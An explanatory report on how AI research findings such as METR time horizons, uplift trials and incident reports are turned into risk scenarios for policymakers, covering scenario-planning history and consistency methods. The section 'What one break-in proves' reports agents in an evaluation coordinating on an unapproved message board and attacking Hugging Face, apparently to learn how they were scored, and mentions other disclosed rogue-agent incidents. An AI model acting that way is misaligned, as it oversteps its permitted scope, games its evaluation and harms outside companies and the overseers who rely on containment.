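# How published AI research is turned into risk scenarios for policymakers

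## What is a risk scenario, and why do policymakers use one?

A risk scenario is an account of how events could lead to some harm, written so that a government or a company can check its plans before those events happen. Military strategists, oil companies and nuclear regulators used scenarios long before anyone wrote them about artificial intelligence (AI). Writers of AI scenarios draw much of their material from published research, such as benchmark scores, controlled trials and measurements of how fast systems improve. Officials seldom find the answers they need in that research, and a scenario is one way to apply it to the questions they have to settle.

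METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, based on how long those tasks take a skilled human. The UK Government Office for Science reports in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that the time horizon on software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. By November 2026, METR was reporting time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

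Suppose a health minister has to decide whether to spend more on protecting hospital computers from criminals who use AI. The 27-hour figure won't settle the decision. The Government Office for Science warns that the benchmark covers particular tasks at partial reliability, and cautions against assuming that AI would be equally autonomous on other tasks. Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out who attacks, how well hospitals defend themselves and what an outage does to patients. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is an input to a risk model, never its output, because a decision-maker needs an estimate of harm and its likelihood.

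### Four kinds of statement about the same future

Analysts trying to get from the score to the decision make four kinds of statement, which readers often confuse. The following examples show each kind for the hospitals. The numbers are invented, except for METR's figures.

A projection extends a measured trend into the future under a stated assumption. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, 27 hours in November 2026 becomes about 270 hours a year later, which is nearly seven working weeks. The projection is uncertain because the doubling may not continue at that rate.

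A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, in terms that someone can score against the outcome. An example is "There is a 60 per cent chance that METR will report a time horizon above 200 hours by the end of 2027", which anyone can score on 1 January 2028.

A scenario is a coherent account of how events could unfold, offered as possible but not necessarily likely. For example, a scenario might describe a criminal group that, in 2028, rents AI agents that can work for weeks without help. The group targets a regional hospital network rather than a bank, because the hospitals update their software slowly and can't stay offline for long. Clinics go back to paper records, neighbouring hospitals take the ambulances until they fill up too, and the ministry discovers that three regions were all relying on the same emergency contractor. Even without an estimate of how likely this is,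 an official who reads the scenario knows to check the regions' reliance on that contractor.

A risk estimate attaches a likelihood and a severity to a defined event. An analyst might estimate, for example, that an attack that closes a regional hospital network for over a week has a 2 to 6 per cent chance of happening in any year and would cost £50 million to £200 million. Estimates can also be expressed in words. Paté-Cornell (2025) distinguishes quantitative analysis from qualitative analysis, which describes a risk with adjectives, such as "small" or bigger than some other risk. Either way, a risk estimate is harder to check than a forecast, since a year without an attack is the expected result when the chance is 2 to 6 per cent.

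### Risk as the answer to three questions

The definition of risk behind such estimates comes from two nuclear risk consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks "what is the risk?" is really asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet: a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk *R* is the whole list of *N* such lines:

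R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Why keep a list, when multiplying probability by consequence gives a single tidy number? Suppose one hazard kills ten people every year without fail, and another has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. Both come to ten expected deaths a year, yet only the second calls for an emergency plan on a national scale. So Kaplan and Garrick preferred to call risk "probability *and* consequence". To draw it, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and, for each one, adds up its own probability and those of everything worse. The result is a falling curve that gives the chance of at least ten deaths, at least 100, at least 1,000 and so on. For them the curve was the risk, and its average was too small a thing to stand in for it. (They went on to say that one curve is too small as well, because the analyst is unsure where the curve lies and should draw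 a family of them.)

They also separated risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowing boat than in a liner. A capable AI model is like the ocean in this example, which is why Touzet and colleagues treat capability as a stand-in for hazard and use other factors to assess the risk.

One objection is that nobody can list every scenario. Critics of nuclear power said this in the 1970s because they feared accidents that no analyst had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and added a line to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. We always have one piece of evidence about that probability, which is that none of those scenarios has happened yet. This is some evidence of safety for reactors that run for years with little change in design. It is much weaker evidence for AI systems whose time horizon doubles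 in under four months, because most of the record describes systems that are already out of date.

An analyst can assign a probability to "other" only by treating probability as a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick did. They reserved the word "frequency" for what repeated trials can show. When data are scarce, they wrote, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability", so on their view a lack of data doesn't justify withholding a number.

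### Deep uncertainty

Many scenario writers disagree with them on that point. The Government Office for Science holds that uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved with more data or calculated probabilities, and it declines to estimate how likely its scenarios are. It means deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of possible outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* distinguishes disagreements over how the system works, over the probabilities, and over how to value the results. All three could arise in the hospital case. One expert thinks longer time horizons help attackers most, while another thinks defenders gain more. They put different odds on a long outage. A third person, who runs a clinic, doesn't accept that preventing a rare outage is worth slower computers every day. An analyst could still average their probabilities,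 but the result would not represent what any of them believes.

People who work on futures in this way distinguish between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A possible future is one that nothing known rules out, such as a night on which AI agents shut down every hospital in a country. A future is plausible if someone can explain, from present understanding, how the world would get there, as with the regional outage above. Probable futures are the ones people expect if present trends continue, such as more AI-written fraud in hospital inboxes. Preferred futures are the ones people want, and they vary from person to person; a ministry might want one in which hospitals use the same AI systems to find and fix their weak points first. Scenario writers spend most of their time on plausible futures.

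### Kahn, Wack and the reactor engineers

The use of scenarios to explore possible futures began with nuclear war, about which nobody had data. Herman Kahn was a strategist at RAND, a research organisation set up to advise the US military. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) recounts how in 1957 Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann distinguished "statistical uncertainty", the random variation that mathematics can handle, from "real uncertainty", which arose because people held different assumptions and wanted different things. Kahn used scenarios to deal with real uncertainty. The word came from Hollywood, where it meant the outline of a proposed film. *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (Mechanical Dolphin, 2024), a blog essay, credits the borrowing to Leo Rosten, a screenwriter who also worked for RAND. Kahn wanted a scenario to show how a situation might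 come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

In *The Use of Scenarios*, adapted from a book he wrote with Anthony Wiener, Kahn (1967) denied that scenarios were predictive devices. He valued plausibility but warned analysts against considering only plausible scenarios, because history is full of sequences of events so odd that "a man who knew no history might not believe any". He told critics who found scenarios divorced from reality to criticize the particular scenario, not the method. That reply is partly fair, but it makes the method very hard to refute.

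Kahn left RAND and in 1961 co-founded the Hudson Institute, which introduced scenarios to corporations. Pierre Wack, an economist with the oil company Shell in France, attended its seminars. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) admits that his first attempt did not help decision-makers. His team had combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to produce four futures. The team got more useful results by separating what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that had already happened but whose consequences had yet to arrive. For example, after heavy rain on the upper Ganges, towns downstream will flood within days. Wack's team saw that Iran's oil reserves would shrink relative to its output in every scenario, and concluded that Iran would start raising its prices instead of its output.

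The most famous evidence that scenario planning works is rather weak. Shell's reputation for foresight rests on the claim that its scenarios prepared managers for the 1973 oil crisis. Fosbrook, who worked from archives, finds the link between the scenarios and Shell's later success questionable, and points out that business publishers had a financial interest in promoting the story.

The reactor engineers had the opposite problem, because they knew precisely which accident they feared but had no idea how likely it was. A 1957 study for the US Atomic Energy Commission calculated alarming consequences for a worst-case accident, but some of the experts it consulted refused to estimate the probability because giving a number would suggest that it could be known. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the Commission's successor, a contractor tried again in the 1960s and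 produced estimates ranging from one catastrophic accident in 10⁸ years of operation to one in 10¹⁶ years. The longer period is about 700,000 times the age of the universe.

Much of the trouble came from failures with a common cause. Suppose a reactor has two pumps, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if one failure in ten comes from a botched maintenance job that disables both pumps, they fail together about once in 1,000 demands, ten times as often.

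Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Commission directed the Reactor Safety Study, which appeared in final form in October 1975. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A fault tree is a diagram that begins with the unwanted event and works backward through its causes, which the analyst joins with AND gates (all the causes must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). An event tree begins with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe, and works forward, splitting at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it doesn't.

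An event tree and a fault tree would both suit the hospital. The event tree would begin with an intrusion. Suppose monitoring misses three in ten intrusions, and the backups then fail in two in ten of those cases. Six in 100 intrusions would then end in a long outage (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). The fault tree would show that the backups fail because the attackers reached the backup copies OR because nobody had practised restoring them.

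The study's reception shows why numbers of this sort need caution. The team was much better at identifying which accidents mattered than at estimating how often they would happen. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the Commission, told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methods but found that the team had badly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the regulator's historian, notes that the team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred there.

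### Two traditions, three products

Kahn and Wack began a tradition of exploring contrasting futures, and reactor engineers began one of calculating the risk of a defined accident. Both can use numbers. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019), for example, sets out a method in which computers test a plan against many futures without predicting which will come true. A more practical difference is how people in each tradition use the word "scenario". At Shell it meant a whole business environment, while for Kaplan and Garrick it meant one line in a table, such as "pipe break". Asking for the probability of a scenario makes good sense for a pipe break but is a much stranger request for a whole business environment.

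Neither tradition transfers easily to AI. Reactor methods assume that engineers can list in advance the ways a system can fail, and Jackson and colleagues think this fits poorly with general-purpose systems used in open-ended settings. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suspect that fault trees and event trees are too simple on their own, because a catastrophe would also involve politics, markets and the way they interact. In practice, policymakers receive three kinds of document.

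The first is a set of futures, like the five that the UK government published for 2030. It is useful for testing whether a plan would still work if the world turned out differently. In the RAND paper *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) favoured a range of scenarios over a single one that the reader has to accept or reject. With a set, the health minister can ask whether a second emergency contractor would be worth having even if AI progress stalled. But a set without likelihoods is no use for deciding between hospital security and flood defences.

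A quantified risk pathway is the sequence of events that leads from an AI capability or failure to real harm, with a number on each step. A minister can use it to judge how large a risk is compared with other risks, which safeguard would reduce it most, and whether it exceeds what society will tolerate. Touzet and colleagues want regulators to make that last comparison routinely, and the European Union's code of practice already calls for some form of risk modelling by developers of the most advanced models. The results cover only the pathways that analysts thought to include.

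A single storyline follows one course of events closely. One example is *AI 2027*, a narrative that a group of AI forecasters published in 2025. This format is useful for Kahn's questions about how we could get from here to there and who would have to decide what on the way. Kahn listed among the advantages of scenarios that writing one forces analysts to work out details they could skip in a more abstract treatment. The shared contractor is that kind of detail. In the same list, he added in brackets that scenarios may do "little or nothing" for the possibilities they leave out.

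## What can a technical finding support in a scenario?

In the hospital scenario, a criminal group rents AI agents in 2028 and uses them to close a regional hospital network for more than a week. For this to happen, the agents must be good enough, criminals must get hold of them, the attack must work on a real network, and the hospitals must fail to recover quickly. No single study covers all four conditions. A benchmark might provide evidence about the agents' skill, and a past incident about whether such attacks work, but for the recovery time the ministry would do better to ask the people who run the backups. Even when every finding in a scenario is sound, the scenario can mislead if its writer uses evidence for one condition to support the others.

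### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A high score shows that a system can do tasks of that kind with the tools and instructions the testers gave it. It is also decent evidence that the system is better at those tasks than one with a lower score, but it is harder to tell how much better. If a system's score on finding software flaws rises from 40 to 60 per cent, the extra flaws it finds might all be trivial, or one might be in the program that every hospital uses for prescriptions.

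Benchmarks also cover some kinds of work much better than others. The research group Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up and found them on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, so developers can train a system by rewarding it for correct ones. Epoch AI cautions that work which is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way. A scenario about AI that persuades voters therefore can't assume that AI has improved at persuasion as fast as it has at programming.

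### METR's time horizon

The time horizon is an attempt to give benchmark scores a unit that outsiders can picture. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed it because the real-world meaning of benchmark results was unclear, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI agent six times on every task. Then it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, P, to the time *t* that a task takes a person:

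P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Fitting the curve gives *a* and *b* for each agent. The 50 per cent time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve equals one half, where a = b ln t. Requiring a higher success rate gives a shorter horizon. If *b* were 1, for example, the 80 per cent horizon would be a quarter of the 50 per cent one, so an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of less than seven hours.

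The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. The people used for comparison are also newcomers to the job. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, because someone who already knew the project would need less time. The criminals in the hospital scenario rented agents "that can work for weeks without help". Even a time horizon of several weeks would not support that phrase, only something like "agents that succeed about half the time at self-contained software tasks which would take a skilled newcomer several weeks".

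The 50 per cent rule matters more for some scenarios than for others. A hospital can't let agents change its prescription system if they fail half the time. A criminal might not mind, since he can try again, and it is tempting to conclude that four attempts would give him a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁴). METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, show why that is wrong. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed group, so a patient attacker would get to roughly two tasks in three. (He could also go looking for easier victims, which a benchmark doesn't allow.)

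The numbers can be imprecise. The 12 hours that the Government Office for Science cites for February 2026 matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, as 5.3 to 66 hours. The Government Office for Science warns about partial reliability in the same passage but leaves out the interval. The interval is wide partly because METR has too few long tasks. METR also often has to estimate how long these tasks take people. In January 2026 it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

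The 27-hour figure comes from the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses new and harder tasks. A writer who divides 27 by 12 and concludes that AI more than doubled its abilities between February and November is therefore comparing results from two different sets of tasks.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than any single horizon estimate. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

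Even if the doubling time for AI time horizons is correct, some doublings can be harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A time horizon measures task length in human working time, so a scenario writer shouldn't present a tenfold increase in it as a tenfold increase in capability.

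### From the test to the office

METR mostly chooses tasks that are self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a computer to mark. Most jobs aren't like that. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when graded on the whole piece of work instead of by automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations for the November update, and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

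Companies have begun to publish figures from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers coding agents on research tasks inside the company. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished 46 per cent without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they vary widely with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Still, by these estimates the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours.

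Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do. At 80 per cent success, he calculates that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are uncertain because the benchmark horizons are converted from scores on a general capability index, which critics say may not suit the purpose. Even if the ratios are several times too large, the gap would still matter to a ministry.

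A writer can reasonably depict agents in 2028 taking on longer software tasks than they do now, since both the benchmark and the in-house figures are rising. The writer needs other evidence to depict agents disabling a hospital, because that task has no clear specification and people are defending the network.

### Trials with programmers

A controlled trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI, or with different AI systems, and compares the results. It can measure uplift, the increase in someone's ability to do something that comes from having access to AI. A benchmark can't measure uplift because it tests the AI system without a human user.

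The result of METR's best-known trial is now out of date. Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 per cent longer over their tasks when they used AI tools. METR began a second trial that August, with newer tools and more developers. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they don't trust its results. More and more developers refused to take part, because they didn't want to do any work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

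So METR compared two AI models instead. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

If certain research tasks go 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one, a scenario writer can claim that the newer model speeds up this sort of work, but not that research as a whole now goes 1.8 times as fast. Suppose a researcher spends ten hours of a 40-hour week on such tasks. At 1.8 times the speed, those tasks take about five and a half hours, and the whole week's work takes 11 per cent less time. To estimate the effect on research as a whole, the scenario writer would need to know how researchers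 spend the rest of their time.

### A worked example: 153 novices in a laboratory

AI models do very well on written biology tests, and governments worry that they could help untrained people misuse biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff marked the samples without knowing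 which group they came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who did not have AI (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate from a baseline of 6.6 per cent to under 2 per cent, or raising it to about 17 per cent.

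So few people finished that Hong and colleagues calculate they would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. They therefore also looked at partial results. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The team also pooled all five tasks in a model, which gave an estimated benefit from AI of 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

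At most, this evidence supports a scenario sentence like "In mid-2025, novices with a stocked laboratory and the best AI models probably got somewhat further than novices with only the internet, but few in either group finished."

The figure of 1.4 refers to a single typical task, and its range includes no benefit. On the complete sequence, the group with AI did slightly worse. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the separate tasks into one project. These results therefore don't support the more alarming claim that "AI makes an amateur 40 per cent more likely to build a virus".

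The trial also does not prove that AI gives amateurs no help with dangerous biology. It had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling, so its failure to detect an effect is weak evidence that there was none. It also left out trained biologists, who are better placed to spot a model's mistakes, and it tested mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, partly because both the tools and people's skill with them will change.

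### Between capability and harm

Even a large and certain uplift would leave most of a risk pathway unknown. Suppose a trial showed that AI triples the share of amateurs who can break into a practice network. If ten amateurs a year try to break into real hospital networks, and one in 1,000 would have succeeded without AI, tripling that rate produces about three break-ins a century. If 10,000 try, it produces 30 a year. The trial result would be the same in both cases, because they differ only in how many people want to attack a hospital, which no test of an AI model can measure.

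Jackson and colleagues model the risk from AI systems, including their tools and interfaces, rather than from models alone. A model without tools that can describe an attack poses a different risk from an agent with internet access and a budget. Estimating damage from a benchmark score therefore requires a series of further quantities, most of which come from outside AI research.

### What one break-in proves

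Incident reports describe real events, so they are very good evidence that something can happen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. The incident shows that separated agents can find one another and attack an outside company, which a sceptic could have dismissed as science fiction before July.

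A ministry can't estimate from this incident how often to expect another. Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58 per cent, but that isn't the chance that an agent will attack somebody, because the agents were reading the same message board and their choices weren't independent. Counting the incident as one event is closer to the truth. To estimate a rate, an analyst needs to know how many similar evaluations ran without a break-in, and how many break-ins nobody noticed. A ministry would need very different plans for a rate of one in 100 evaluations than for one in 100,000.

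Even a longer list of incidents does not show how often agents misbehave. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Agents may have behaved worse in those months, or the company may have searched those months more thoroughly.

The details of an incident also limit which scenarios it can support. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. That fits a scenario in which agents cause damage while trying to score well, but one in which they set out to hurt a hospital would need other evidence.

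### The 80 per cent that disappeared

Once there are enough incidents, someone will calculate a percentage, and more people will see the percentage than the method behind it. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security, claimed that AI was behind about 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, which lock a victim's files until the victim pays. Such a striking figure would appeal to a health minister's speechwriter.

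The figure came from a collection of about 2,800 incidents and included every attack by a group that the paper classed as a user of AI, whether or not anyone used AI in that attack. If a gang carried out 100 attacks and asked a chatbot to polish one ransom note, all 100 would be counted. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper offered no good evidence for classing the groups that way. MIT Sloan took the paper down and said that a revision was under way, The Register reported in November 2025.

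Anyone who traced the number to the paper could have asked what it counted before putting it in a scenario. The withdrawal leaves the true share unknown and doesn't show that it is low. A scenario writer can still have a ransomware gang use AI, as long as they don't imply that four in five already do.

### Expert judgement

Where there are no data, scenario writers ask specialists. The answers show what informed people believe and why, which helps writers find steps that an outsider would miss, but they are not observations. Hong and colleagues had a rare chance to compare forecasts with results. Before the results were in, subject specialists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They misjudged how hard the work was, and they expected AI to more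 than double the success rate. The research team's own planning assumptions, 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, were further off.

Experts can also overestimate progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March she thought that was much too low and raised her forecast to over 100 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, which is closer to her first forecast than to her second, though a change in the tasks makes both hard to score. An expert's forecast is easiest to use when it includes the date it was made and the reasons for it.

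### Late evidence and missing evidence

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the paper in February 2026. A minister who reads it in December 2026 is reading about models well over a year old. GPT-5, which was among the newest models in the trial and arrived only partway through, has a time horizon of a little over two hours. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a six-month delay alone leaves the models in a new paper with about a third of the horizon of the models on sale.

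Producing scenarios adds further delay. The UK government built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published it in April 2025. The second set, published in June 2026, included a time-horizon figure from February. METR's measurements also trail the technology. METR takes at least a week or two to measure each model, skips some models, and includes only models that are already public in its regular published series. For a scenario, the date of the system tested therefore matters more than the date of the report, which can be much later.

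Some evidence is never published. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but outsiders now have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

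Missing evidence can bias a scenario in either direction. A company might hold back a result that makes its product look dangerous, or one that would show rivals how capable it is. Biologists may also withhold results because publishing them could be risky, and an advisory board reviewed those risks before authorising publication of the novice trial. A writer who can't see the missing results can at least find out who had the power to remove them. METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic used that power, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

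## How are sets of contrasting futures built?

A health minister cannot learn from any study how fast AI will improve by 2030, whether criminals will be able to download the best models, or how far hospitals will trust AI with their computers. People who build sets of scenarios vary these unknowns and describe a few of the worlds that could result. The simplest way is to cross two unknowns. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025), for example, gets four futures by crossing advances in AI with the development of workers' talent. A grid like that fits on one page, but it has no room for a third unknown, such as relations between the United States and China. Each extra unknown with two outcomes doubles the number of futures, so anyone who adds more needs a way to discard most of the combinations.

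### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had to build its scenarios quickly in 2023 to have them ready for the AI Safety Summit that November. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes how the team drew on more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government, and grouped an initial list of 27 uncertainties into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that greatly affect the outcome and whose course is unknown. The five were AI capability, ownership and access, safety, level of use, and geopolitics.

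For each of the five uncertainties, the GO-Science team described two extreme outcomes for 2030. For access, one extreme was that big technology companies control the leading models, and the other was that start-ups and open-source developers have plenty of their own. GO-Science admits that this was "unrealistically binary", but it limited the possible combinations to 32 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

The team then compared each pair of outcomes and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these to help find five that were diverse and interesting. After that, the team wrote full narratives, restoring the detail they had stripped out, and scored each story from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. "AI Disappoints", for example, scored 1 for both capability and access.

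### A consistency check by hand

Listing combinations and removing the contradictory ones is called morphological analysis. A small version for the health ministry might have three factors: whether AI progress to 2030 is fast or slow, whether access to the best models is open (anyone can download them) or controlled, and whether hospitals let AI agents run their computer systems or use agents only to assist staff.

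The ministry's analysts take the states two at a time and ask whether both could be true in the same world.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Open access | Controlled access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open access** | yes | yes | | |
| **Controlled access** | yes | no | | |
| **Agents run systems** | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **Agents assist staff** | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The scenario writers have ruled out two pairs of outcomes. They think that if progress is slow, agents will stay too unreliable to run a hospital's systems. They also think slow progress would give open models time to catch up, so no company could keep the best models to itself. They now apply both rules to the eight combinations.

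| | Progress | Access | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fast | open | run systems | survives |
| 2 | fast | open | assist staff | survives |
| 3 | fast | controlled | run systems | survives |
| 4 | fast | controlled | assist staff | survives |
| 5 | slow | open | run systems | removed |
| 6 | slow | open | assist staff | survives |
| 7 | slow | controlled | run systems | removed (both rules) |
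| 8 | slow | controlled | assist staff | removed |

Five combinations are left. When every factor has two states, ruling out one pair of states removes a quarter of the combinations, however many factors there are. In the UK exercise, a single mistaken "no" could therefore wrongly exclude eight of the 32 futures.

The second rule shows how easily experts can disagree about whether to rule out a combination. It would have removed AI Disappoints, which combined slow progress with tightly controlled access. The UK team allowed that combination in 2023, but raised the scenario's access score in the 2026 version because it thought open models would probably still be reasonably accessible.

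Checking factors in pairs also misses conflicts that appear only when three are combined. A hospital might be able to afford any two of new scanners, more nurses and better backups, but not all three.

### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed cross-impact balance analysis to account for weak influences between factors and the way they add up, which a table of yes-or-no answers can't show. According to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*, analysts score how far each state of one factor promotes or inhibits each state of every other factor, using published research, expert opinion or their own estimates.

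Suppose the ministry's panel scores how strongly each development promotes or hinders another, from −3 to +3. It gives fast progress +2 for promoting controlled access, because leading developers will guard their best models, and +2 for promoting agents that run hospital systems, because the agents will work well enough. Controlled access gets +1 for promoting these agents, since a hospital can hold a known supplier to account, and +1 for promoting fast progress, since developers earn more. The agents get +1 for promoting fast progress, because hospitals pay for them, but the panel sees no effect on access. Replacing either the cause or the effect with its opposite reverses the sign of the score.

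To test a scenario *z*, the analysts take each factor *j* in turn and add up the support that each of its possible states *l* gets from the rest of the scenario:

S(j, l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), summed over every factor i other than j

Here zᵢ is the state of factor *i* in the scenario, and C is the panel's score for its effect on *l*. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, no other state has more support than the one in the scenario.

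Combination 4 fails because its agents only assist staff, which scores −3, while agents that run systems score +3 (+2 from fast progress and +1 from controlled access). Only combinations 3 and 6 pass, leaving two of the eight futures. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) includes an example in which five factors with three states each give 243 combinations, of which only two are consistent.

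An analyst can repair a failed combination by switching each badly supported state to the best-supported one, which turns combination 4 into combination 3. In larger networks, changing one factor often leaves another badly supported. A computer can therefore repeat the step until the scenario stops changing or enters a cycle, as *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes.

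In each of the two surviving futures, all the factors push in the same direction. The method eliminated combination 4, in which AI is very capable but hospitals keep it under supervision, although people who know how hospitals buy software might consider it the most likely of the eight. The analysts can see which scores eliminated it. If the panel overlooked medical liability, the analysts can add it as a fourth factor, and a strong enough score against agents running systems would bring combination 4 back.

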